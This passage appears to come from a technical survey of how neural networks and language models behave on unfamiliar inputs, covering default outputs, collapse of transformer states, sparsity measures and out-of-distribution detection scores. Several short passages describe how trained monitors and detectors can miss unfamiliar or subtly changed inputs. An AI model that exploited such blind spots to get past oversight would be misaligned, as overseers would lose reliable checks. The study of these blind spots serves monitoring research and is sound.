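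For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, the default output is each class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, which seems suitably low for an unfamiliar input. But if 90% of the training examples belong to one class, the default is 90% confidence in that class.

### The trend across datasets

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets, using cross-entropy, squared error and Gaussian losses. The unfamiliar inputs included covariate shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from patients in another country and product reviews by other customers.

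They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate, simple classifier to tell it from the training set. The test set's OOD score was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct source, ranging from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from its default output. For all three losses, the outputs were closer to the default when the OOD score was higher.

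The Gaussian networks' predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make every output smaller.

The evidence for transformers, the type of network behind language models, is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers tested only one transformer, a small language model called DistilBERT, on a single dataset of Amazon reviews. To make the shift larger, they kept only misclassified reviews from the unfamiliar set. Classifiers tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average output towards the default.

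The paper acknowledges that the OOD score can be high even for pictures the network handles well. For example, a test set made up entirely of one kind of training picture would score high because it would be easy to distinguish from the full training set.

### How the signal fades

A layer computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the incoming feature vector, W the weights, b the biases and σ a simple nonlinear function. Any part of φ perpendicular to every row of W contributes nothing to Wφ. Features of training inputs lie mostly along a few directions, and training shapes W to respond to those directions.

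Suppose the final layer of a two-class network computes a score 2φ₁ + 0φ₂ + 2.2 and converts it to a probability of class A. The bias of 2.2 alone gives a probability of 90%, which is the share of class A in the training data. A familiar input of class B has features (−3, 0.5), so its score is −3.8 and the probability of A is 2%. An unfamiliar input has features (−0.1, 3.04). This vector is as long as the first, but it points almost entirely along φ₂, which has a weight of zero. Its score is therefore 2.0, and the probability of A is 88%.

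Kang and colleagues looked for this pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. In the later layers, Wφ shrank relative to its size for training inputs, and it shrank further with each layer. A decreasing share of φ lay in the directions that W amplifies most. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution. They found similar trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers.

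Two other studies help explain why the constants hold the default and why unfamiliar inputs add so little to it. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that early in training, networks go through a phase of giving the average training answer to every input. They proved this for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step, with biases. All the training examples share the constant part of the input, so the network learns to link that part to the average answer faster than it learns the differences between examples. The proof covers only the start of training, and later training could in principle move the average out of the biases.

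In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) tracked how a network's features move during training. Before training, when the weights are random, the features of all inputs lie close together. Each training step then moves an input's features by an amount that depends on how similarly that input and the training examples respond to weight changes, so the features of inputs unlike the training data move little. In a network trained on digits, the features of clothing pictures stayed near the common starting point while those of digits moved away.

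### What the theory assumes

Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes. The network has no internal biases and uses ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. They also assume that training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

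Under these assumptions, training a sufficiently deep and wide network produces weight matrices that are close to rank one, so each layer responds to little more than a single direction in its input. If, at any one layer, an input's features have little component along that direction, the final output is small. The researchers consider this likely for unfamiliar inputs because nothing in training aligns such inputs' features with that direction, but the theorem does not prove it.

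To analyze the constants, they add one bias at the end of the network and show that it depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the default answer if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but they may not.

The theory also assumes that inputs have length at most 1. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the argument covers inputs that point in unfamiliar directions but not unusually large ones.

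### Unfamiliar inputs with strong features

Some unfamiliar inputs produce a stronger signal than familiar ones. Kang and colleagues made adversarial digits by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raised the classifier's loss. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals by the OOD score, but their features were larger at every layer and their outputs were further from the default. The researchers suggest that the changes align the features with the weights.

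Image damage that isn't designed to mislead the network can have the same effect. When faces were blurred, a network that estimated age drifted towards its default. But when impulse noise was added, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the features grew and the network predicted higher ages. The paper tentatively suggests that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, whether an input contains something the weights respond to matters more than how unfamiliar the input is.

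Later papers disagree about how common shrinking is. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detection method, reports that the mean, spread and maximum of a network's activations are higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones in most feature dimensions. But Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in a range of ImageNet networks, natural photographs from outside the known classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs did, while noise and other artificial images tended to have shorter ones. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier reports of shrinking relied mostly on simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

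Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Müller and Hein measured the length of the features before the final layer, while Kang and colleagues measured the signal after multiplication by the weights. As the two-class example shows, a long vector can still produce a weak signal. The inputs also differed, since Kang and colleagues used familiar classes under changed conditions. A clear photograph of a new kind of object may well contain more that the weights respond to than a blurred photograph of a known one. Fading is therefore a poor general assumption for new classes, which also limits monitors that score inputs by feature length.

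### Networks that diverge instead

A network's output can also grow without limit as its input moves away from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Exactness at Inference* through the geometry of ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and compute a straight-line function in each. No training data lies beyond the outermost regions, so the network extends the last straight line indefinitely.

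The main example is a network trained to compute x² for x from −3 to 3. The curve's slope near x = 3 is about 6, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 20 it gives 111 instead of 400. Another network, trained with GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x extrapolates almost perfectly because the correct continuation is a straight line.

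Rocha and colleagues limit the claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. They accept that networks with high-dimensional inputs often revert to a constant, and give three reasons: softmax confines probabilities to a fixed range, normalisation limits activations, and distant inputs in high dimensions leave little besides the bias to determine the output. The first reason does not explain reversion, because a bounded output may settle at an extreme instead of at the training average. Softmax stops a probability from exceeding 1, but the scores it is computed from can still grow, and the paper cites a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

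Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers leaves the result unchanged. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

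Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On small proteins, a network with layer normalisation before every hidden layer scored 0.60 and one without it scored 0.58. On larger proteins, the scores were 0.50 and 0.31. The bound also made predictions more accurate in this case, but they stress that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

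Rocha and colleagues give the example of a controller that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and receives an image brighter than any in training. If the output diverges, a simple voltage limit can catch it. If the controller reverts to the average training voltage, the command stays within the limit but may still drive the arm into an obstacle. They argue that reverting to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

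### Whether the default is cautious

If the default is predictable, a designer can try to make it safe. Kang and colleagues did this for selective classification, in which a system either names a class or abstains. The system earns +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network predicts the reward for each option, and the system picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

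Because the network trains on squared error, its default prediction for each option is that option's average reward. If a class makes up a share p of the training data, the average reward for choosing it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

The average reward for choosing any class is −3.5 with ten equally common classes and −1.5 with two, so the default in both cases is to abstain. If one of two classes makes up 90% of the data, the average reward for choosing it is +0.5, so the default is to act. This holds whenever one class makes up more than 80% of the data.

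Suppose such a system labels database columns as disposable or protected, and 90% of its training columns were disposable. For a protected column it recognises, it predicts +1 for "protected" and −4 for "disposable". Suppose also that, as columns become less familiar, these predictions move linearly towards their defaults of −3.5 and +0.5. After about 22% of the distance, both are negative and the system abstains. After about 89%, the prediction for "disposable" becomes positive, and the system labels a protected column as disposable. Tests on moderately unfamiliar columns would show the system abstaining but miss its errors on the least familiar ones.

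A default is therefore cautious only if the training objective and the mix of training examples make it so. If the penalty for wrongly choosing "disposable" were 20 instead of 4, the average reward for choosing it would be 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the default would be to abstain. The penalty has to reflect the harm of the action, and the decision to hold an action for review should depend on the same harm.

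Kang and colleagues compared three systems on four image datasets: a reward predictor, an ordinary classifier, and an oracle that abstained when its confidence fell below the best possible threshold, which they set using the unfamiliar test data. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The reward predictor's lead over the ordinary classifier grew, and it was large compared with its gap to the oracle.

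The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline because abstaining was never the right answer in its training. A fairer baseline, also without access to unfamiliar data, would abstain whenever its top probability fell below 80%, the break-even point under these rewards. The comparison shows that the training objective changes what a system does on unfamiliar inputs, but not that predicting rewards works better than a simple confidence threshold. The researchers say their method is probably not the best available.

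Language models also have default answers, but these seem to come from a different part of the training data, the unfamiliar examples used in fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on exam and trivia questions. When a test question went beyond what the model had learned in its original training, the model's answers drifted towards those given for unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions used in fine-tuning were B half the time and C the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities for B and C each moved towards 50%.

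Rewards had a similar effect. With +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, it abstained more often instead. It also matters which training questions are labeled "I don't know". A model trained to give that answer to unfamiliar trivia questions gave it more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned regardless of familiarity, the model's answers did not vary with familiarity.

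The same experiments included reward models, which score the answers of other models. If all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, its scores for new unfamiliar answers drifted towards the maximum, whether or not they were correct. A monitor that is a trained network could fail in the same way. If 2% of the runs in its training data ended in failure, its default estimate of the risk is 2%, so it could give a reassuringly low score to a run unlike any it has seen.

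## Lost distinctions inside language models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. It normally predicts the next token using only the last token's vector after the last layer, called the final state. As with the image classifier's features, two texts with nearly the same final state will usually get the same answer, even if the correct answers differ.

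Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Information moves between tokens only through attention. At each layer, an attention step scores the current token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. A residual connection adds this average to the token's existing vector, and a small network then processes the sum. An average over more tokens usually depends less on each one.

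### How averaging erases a difference

Suppose each token is a single number, 0 or 1, and attention weights all tokens equally. A zero followed by 31 ones averages 31/32, or 0.96875. A zero followed by 32 ones averages 32/33, or about 0.96970. With unlimited precision, a later layer could amplify this difference and recover the number of ones.

But many language models store numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format whose only values between 0.5 and 1 are multiples of 1/256. The first average is exactly 248/256. The second is about 248.24/256, which is rounded to 248/256 when stored, so no later layer can distinguish the texts.

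With 511 or more ones, the average rounds to exactly 1, so it no longer shows that there was a zero. A 32-bit format has the same problem with longer inputs. Its values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so neighbouring counts start to share a value somewhere above 4,000 ones. Real models have thousands of numbers per token and uneven attention weights, so these lengths illustrate the mechanism but do not predict when a real model would fail.

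### A proof for texts that end in a repeated token

Barbero and colleagues proved a similar result for whole decoder-only transformers and called it representational collapse. They compare a text of n tokens with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. Let v be the final state for the shorter text and v* the final state for the longer one. For every ε > 0, once n is large enough,

‖v − v*‖₁ < ε

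where the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The theorem assumes that token vectors stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes that positional encodings, the numbers that tell attention where tokens are, have an effect that fades to zero with distance.

The proof goes layer by layer. Because the attention scores are bounded, the weight on any single token, including the extra one, shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The weights on the other tokens therefore become nearly the same in both texts, and so do the two averages. The residual connection then adds the last token's own vector, which is the same in both texts because both end in the same token. The first layer's outputs are therefore nearly equal, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The theorem needs the repetition because, if the texts ended in different tokens, the residual connection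 could carry that difference forward.

The theorem guarantees only that the states become arbitrarily close. Limited precision then makes them equal, so a model asked to count the repeated token must get at least one of the two texts wrong. With lower precision, the states become equal in shorter texts, so quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it faster, could make the model lose distinctions it would otherwise keep.

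The assumption about positions is the weakest part of the argument. Barbero and colleagues show that the result can fail without it, using attention scores that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. As the texts grow, the total difference between the two sets of weights tends to 2(e − 1)/(e + 1), or about 0.92, rather than zero. For the widely used rotary encodings, they took the fading effect from an earlier paper, and they acknowledge that later work found it does not always hold. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, object that no standard application of language models satisfies the assumption. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether the theorem describes real models.

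### Measurements in Gemma and errors in Gemini

Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, how many 1s a sequence contained, and compared the model's final states for sequences that differed by a single 1. When the sequences contained only 1s, the difference between the states was close to the limit of the number format at a length of about 50. When the sequences were random digits ending in either one or two 1s, the difference also tended to shrink, but more slowly.

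This is good evidence that the effect occurs in a trained model, though long runs of a single token are the inputs most likely to produce it. Such runs are rare in prose and more likely in logs, tables and padded files. A small change in formatting can help: in a copying task, the states for strings of ones became nearly identical, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens, as some layers of the later Gemma 2 do, can also help because the average then covers fewer tokens.

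The same paper reports errors in Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. In counting tasks, its most common answer by far was 100, which suggests it was estimating rather than counting.

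These errors are consistent with collapsed states but do not prove that the states collapsed. The researchers did not measure Gemini's internal states, and the theorem about a repeated last token does not apply because the question about the last digit came after the string. Gemini also did better when the prompt included a hint that the answer was not necessarily 1. The zero had its own vector in the model, and the hint probably changed how much that vector contributed to the final state through attention. A distinction can therefore be missing from the final state but still present at an earlier position in the text.

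Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of early tokens by counting the routes that information can take to the final state. The first token can influence every later token, and each of these can pass the information on. The last token has only one route, through its own position at every layer. Treating the attention weights as fixed, they use these routes to derive an upper limit on how much each token can affect the final state. The limit is looser for early tokens, but it does not determine how much of that possible influence a trained model uses.

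### Mixing through depth

Repeated averaging can also erase differences between the tokens of a single text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, compare representational collapse with this effect, which the literature calls rank collapse. Let V be a table with one row per token vector, and let V̂ be the same table with every row replaced by the average row. Rank collapse means that

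‖V − V̂‖ < Δ

for some small Δ, where the bars now denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. All the tokens then have nearly the same vector.

Rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the whole table is within Δ/2 of the average, each row is too, so the last two rows are less than Δ apart. A token's vector does not depend on later tokens, so when the last two tokens are the same, these rows are the final states compared in the 2024 theorem. Representational collapse does not imply rank collapse. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 10 and 10, the last two are identical, but the values are far from their average of 6.7.

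Earlier researchers proved that in transformers without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the distance from the average shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The 2024 theorem instead fixes the number of layers and considers increasingly long text, and it allows for residual connections and nonlinear steps. Barbero, Arroyo and their co-authors think that full rank collapse occurs only in the simplified, linear case.

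The researchers also argue that trained models learn to slow the mixing. Each layer contains many attention heads, which compute separate weighted averages in parallel. Many heads give most of their weight to the first token, usually a marker that opens the text. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the marker contributed a very short vector, so attending to it left the other tokens almost unchanged.

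In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. The pattern was almost absent in small models trained from scratch on 128-token texts, and stronger in those trained on longer texts. Both trends fit the explanation, since larger models and longer texts should cause more mixing.

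A more direct test ran Gemma 7B on two prompts that differed in one word, such as "greatest" and "best". Without the opening marker, the effect of that difference spread much further through the other tokens' vectors. Some of the extra spread may have come from disrupting the model, not just from increased mixing. Removing the marker badly disrupted a small model trained with it always in first place, raising its prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Slower mixing also has a potential drawback, because it limits the effect of changing one word even when the right answer depends on that word.

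### Small changes in long texts

Pasten and colleagues proved a more general result that does not assume a repeated token or fading positions. Their continuity theorem covers decoder-only transformers whose positional encodings stay within fixed bounds and whose internal functions are continuous. For every ε > 0, such a model has a δ > 0 such that if two texts have the same length and last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, their output probabilities differ by at most ε. The same δ works for texts of any length.

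Suppose δ were 0.001 for the database agent, meaning that changing up to 0.1% of the tokens in its prompt, without changing the ending, would shift its output probabilities too little to alter its command. Replacing a 20-token comment about a court order with a harmless comment of the same length would then leave the command unchanged in any prompt of 20,000 tokens or more. The theorem does not give δ for any actual model, so it cannot show whether the replacement stops affecting the command at 20,000 tokens or at 20 billion. The theorem covers a fixed number of written reasoning steps before the answer, but not a number that grows with the length of the text.

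The theorem also implies that a single model cannot learn certain simple patterns together. Pasten and colleagues define a model as eventually learning an infinite sequence if, after some point, it always gives the correct next symbol the highest probability by a fixed margin. A model that eventually learns the all-zero sequence cannot also learn a sequence with ones only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the ones become so rare that the share of positions where the two sequences differ approaches zero. For the same reason, no model covered by the theorem can eventually learn every repeating pattern.

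In tests on strings with a 1 at regular intervals, Llama 2 7B continued the pattern correctly only when the interval was below a certain length. That limit seemed to rise when the prompt contained more repetitions.

To test continuity, Pasten and colleagues gave several models a string of 190 zeros, then 100 variants with one randomly chosen digit changed. No model changed its predicted next digit for any variant. This is weak evidence of a lost distinction, since zero is a sensible next digit even after a string containing a single 1. The models were most sensitive to changes near the end of the string and almost insensitive to changes at the start, but Gemini was better at reporting the first digit than the last. The difference may come from the task, because continuing a sequence depends mostly on recent digits, while Gemini had to report a digit from a named position.

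A test on computer code is more informative because the two inputs in each pair require different answers. The test used 100 Python functions, each in a valid version and a version with a syntax error, which differed by a single token. Models had to say whether the code would compile. Meta's Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, while Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the same answer every time. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models were more sensitive to the difference. The test measured only outputs, so it does not show whether the error was missing from the final state or was present there without affecting the answer.

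### Measuring how sparse a state is

These results all compare one state with another. A monitor with access only to the current input has no second state for comparison, so it would need a sign of trouble in the state itself. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026, accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS for 2026) reports that final states become sparser as problems get harder, which could be such a sign. In a sparse state, a few coordinates hold most of the activity.

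Their main measure is top-k energy, the share of the total squared activation in the largest k% of coordinates:

top-k energy = (sum of h² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of h² over all coordinates)

Here h is the value of a coordinate, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. Suppose a state has ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1. Their squares add up to 9 + 9 = 18. The largest 10% is the single coordinate equal to 3, whose square is 9, so the top-10% energy is 9/18 = 0.5. If all ten coordinates were equal, it would be 0.1.

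Effective rank measures how evenly the energy is spread. With d coordinates and pᵢ the share of the energy in coordinate i, it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / d

A state whose energy is spread evenly over all its coordinates has an effective rank of 1. In the example, one share is 1/2 and nine are 1/18, so the exponential of the entropy is 6 and the effective rank is 0.6, the same as if the energy were spread evenly over six of the ten coordinates. Effective rank describes a single vector, so it is not a measure of rank collapse, which concerns the differences between many vectors.

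Neither measure directly detects a lost distinction. Moving the 3 from the first coordinate to the last makes the state quite different but leaves its top-10% energy and effective rank the same. Two texts can also have identical states even when the energy in those states is spread perfectly evenly across coordinates. A score based on distance from familiar states would at least change when the 3 moves.

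### Four kinds of difficulty

Jin and colleagues used open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They made inputs harder in four ways and recorded the final state just before the model's answer.

The reasoning test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between difficulty level and sparsity was stronger than 0.89 for each of three measures. Accuracy fell as sparsity rose, with a correlation of −0.915 between accuracy and top-10% energy across difficulty levels.

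Jin and colleagues then added wrong options to multiple-choice questions from 14 academic subjects, raising the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20. Average sparsity rose with each increase in nearly every subject. They present this as a way to isolate difficulty, because the question stays the same. But extra options also lengthen the prompt, and the researchers found separately that longer prompts have sparser final states.

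In the conflicting-context test, the prompt contradicted something the model had learned in training. For example, one passage defined a programming variable but called it a "random variable". In Qwen2.5-3B, average top-10% energy was about 0.05 higher with conflicting passages than with accurate ones. It was also higher with conflicting passages in three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

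Finally, they kept a question fixed and increased the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Sparsity rose with length, but almost entirely in the last few layers. Results on mathematics problems also depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder problems had higher top-10% energy at the last layer but slightly lower energy at layer 8.

### Sparsity during training

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. Its facts followed rules such as "if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z". The models had to complete facts from the training data and new facts that followed from the rules. The new facts were split into two test sets, one for rules of three or more steps and one for rules of one or two steps. The short rules were harder because they often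 allowed several answers.

The table gives results for three model sizes after 2,500 training steps. Each cell lists the results for training facts, new facts from long rules and new facts from short rules, in that order.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 64%, 42%, 31% | 42.12%, 42.00%, 42.34% |
| 0.17 billion | 81%, 58%, 37% | 43.56%, 43.52%, 43.69% |
| 1.34 billion | 81%, 63%, 38% | 45.67%, 45.86%, 46.22% |

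Accuracy fell from left to right in every model, but top-10% energy rose steadily only in the largest. Even in that model, it rose by just over half a percentage point, while accuracy fell by more than half. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is learned and appears only in models with enough capacity and training. The results also show that inputs can become much harder for a model without its final states becoming consistently sparser.

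During a longer run of the largest model, top-5% energy on training examples rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 in the first 1,300 steps, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000. Accuracy climbed quickly in the first phase and stayed high in the second. Jin and colleagues interpret this as training first selecting a few useful features, then spreading what was learned over more of them. If so, rare patterns go through less of the second phase, so their states stay sparser. Top-5% energy ended almost where it was before training, so a given level of sparsity does not by itself show how well a model has learned an input.

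The paper supports this account with a theorem about a simplified model, but the theorem matches the experiment only loosely. In the theorem's first phase, the average size of activations falls because of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights, but the experiment used no weight decay. The average can also fall without activations becoming more concentrated. Halving every coordinate in the ten-number example would halve the average but leave the top-10% energy at 0.5.

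### From averages to single inputs

According to Jin and colleagues, the trend is clear across datasets but noisy for individual inputs. They do not state whether they calculated the MATH-500 correlations from 500 individual problems or from five averages, one per difficulty level. Results on DeepMath-103K, a larger collection of mathematics problems with finer difficulty scores, suggest they used averages. The correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy on that dataset was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so energy accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation in difficulty.

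Qwen2.5-7B's correlations on 10,000 of these problems had p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but in a sample that large, even a weak correlation of about 0.23 produces a p-value that small.

Suppose easy problems had an average top-10% energy of 0.60 and hard ones 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. With 1,000 problems per group, the difference between the averages would be about nine times its standard error, so it would almost certainly be real. Yet a monitor that used the energy to tell hard problems from easy ones would have an AUROC of only about 0.61.

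The wording of a prompt can also affect top-10% energy more than its difficulty does. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and varied the text before the question. The average energy across such questions was 0.67 after a true sentence about bananas, 0.69 after a false sentence, and 0.82 after a single random word. A threshold set on one type of prompt could therefore trigger constant alarms on another, or none at all.

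Difficulty is also different from novelty. A familiar type of mathematics problem can be hard, and a model can confidently misread an unfamiliar input. The random word is a mild test of novelty in a trained model, but most of the evidence comes from the artificial world, where the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. Even there, the hardest set differed from the middle one mainly in how many answers fitted the question. The paper's main text labels the middle set in-distribution, but its appendix labels it out-of-distribution.

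The paper's one practical test uses sparsity on single inputs. For each MATH-500 problem, the method selected worked examples with similar content and sparsity to include in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of the problems, compared with 75.2% for an existing way of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500. This test measured which examples help the model, not whether sparsity can identify the problems it will get wrong. Before top-k energy could serve as an alarm, researchers would need to measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones among prompts of the same format and length.

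## Scores computed from a model's activations

Top-k energy depends only on the state it describes. Most scores for image classifiers also use something from training, such as the final layer's weights or the average features of each class. These scores are usually post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it.

In the formulas below, h is the feature vector that enters the final layer. For each class k, that layer computes a logit, z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is the class's weight vector and b_k is its bias. All the formulas give higher values to more abnormal inputs, though many papers use the opposite sign.

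### Scores from the output

The simplest score is the one behind the top-probability detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP score = 1 − max over k of p_k, where p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

It is high when no class clearly beats the others. It costs almost nothing, because the classifier computes these probabilities anyway.

The energy score, which is unrelated to top-k energy, also depends on how large the logits are:

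energy score = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose a familiar picture has logits of 5, 3 and 0, and an unfamiliar one has logits of 1, −1 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is 0.88 for both pictures. Their energy scores are −5.1 and −1.1, so only the energy score separates them. The two scores also give conflicting results for a picture that clearly shows two known objects and has logits of 5, 5 and 0. Its top probability of 0.50 looks suspicious, but its energy score of −5.7 looks normal.

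Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that familiar pictures tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. Their score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the rest. Their proof that LogitGap does at least as well as MSP applies only when MSP divides the logits by a temperature above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the temperature must be above 1,998. Ordinary softmax uses a temperature of 1, so the proof does not cover MSP as people normally use it. LogitGap also does not separate the first two pictures in the example, because the gap is 3.5 for both.

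### Scores from the features

The feature-norm score is the negative distance between an input's features h and the average training feature μ, −‖h − μ‖. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs activate the network weakly. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect this for inputs that resemble two known classes. In a classifier close to neural collapse, all the class means are about equally far from μ, and a point halfway between two class means is closer to μ than either mean is. If the means are at distance 1, the halfway point is at distance 0.5 with three classes and about 0.71 with a thousand. The score needs only μ, but it fails on unfamiliar objects that activate the network strongly, which Müller and Hein found to be common among natural photographs.

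Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to how much training features normally vary in each direction. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, write it as

Mahalanobis score = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean feature of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how training features scatter around their own class means. All classes share the same Σ.

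If a class has its mean at (0, 0) and a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. The point (0, 0.5) is nearer the centre but has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, because training features hardly vary in that direction. An unfamiliar input that the network maps to (1, 0) scores 1²/4 = 0.25 and is treated as normal.

To set up this score, a program runs the training set through the network once and stores the class means and the matrix. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that comes to about 6 million numbers.

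Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The score is ‖h − n_k‖, where n_k is the k-th closest training feature. It can find gaps inside an irregular class that a mean and a covariance would miss, but it needs the features of the individual training pictures. ImageNet has roughly 1.28 million training pictures, whose features come to about 2.6 billion numbers, and each new input requires a search through them.

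Another score measures how much of h lies outside the main subspace, the set of directions that account for most of the variation among training features. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the score is

residual score = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)‖

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-dimensional example, the main subspace is the first axis. The residual is 0 for (2, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 0.5), which is five times the standard deviation of 0.1 along the second axis. A method called ViM turns the residual into an extra logit for "none of the known classes" and lets it compete with the others in the softmax.

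The last family of scores measures how closely an input's features align with the class weights. The basic score is 1 − cos(h − μ, w_c), where c is the predicted class. This makes sense when the features of each class point in roughly the same direction as its weights, as happens in neural collapse. The score needs only μ and the network's existing weights. Liu and Qin's detector combines alignment with feature length.

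The table shows which abnormal features each formula should detect in idealised cases.

| Score | Features shrunk towards the average | Features halfway between two classes | A small component in an unusual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Yes, if classes are equally common | Yes | Rarely |
| Energy | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Feature norm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
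| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Only if it is large compared with normal distances |
| Residual | No | No | Yes |
| Alignment with class weights | No | Yes | Rarely |

Many versions of the distance scores first rescale all feature vectors to the same length. This often improves the scores, but it removes the evidence that a signal has weakened without changing direction. No score in the table can detect an unfamiliar input whose features are identical to those of a familiar one.

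### Atypical is not the same as unfamiliar

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix this, because the scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature scores measure whether an input's features are atypical, and output scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. For example, the dogs were new to the network, but their features were close to those of cats and so were not atypical. Mahalanobis distance therefore had an AUROC of only 0.537.

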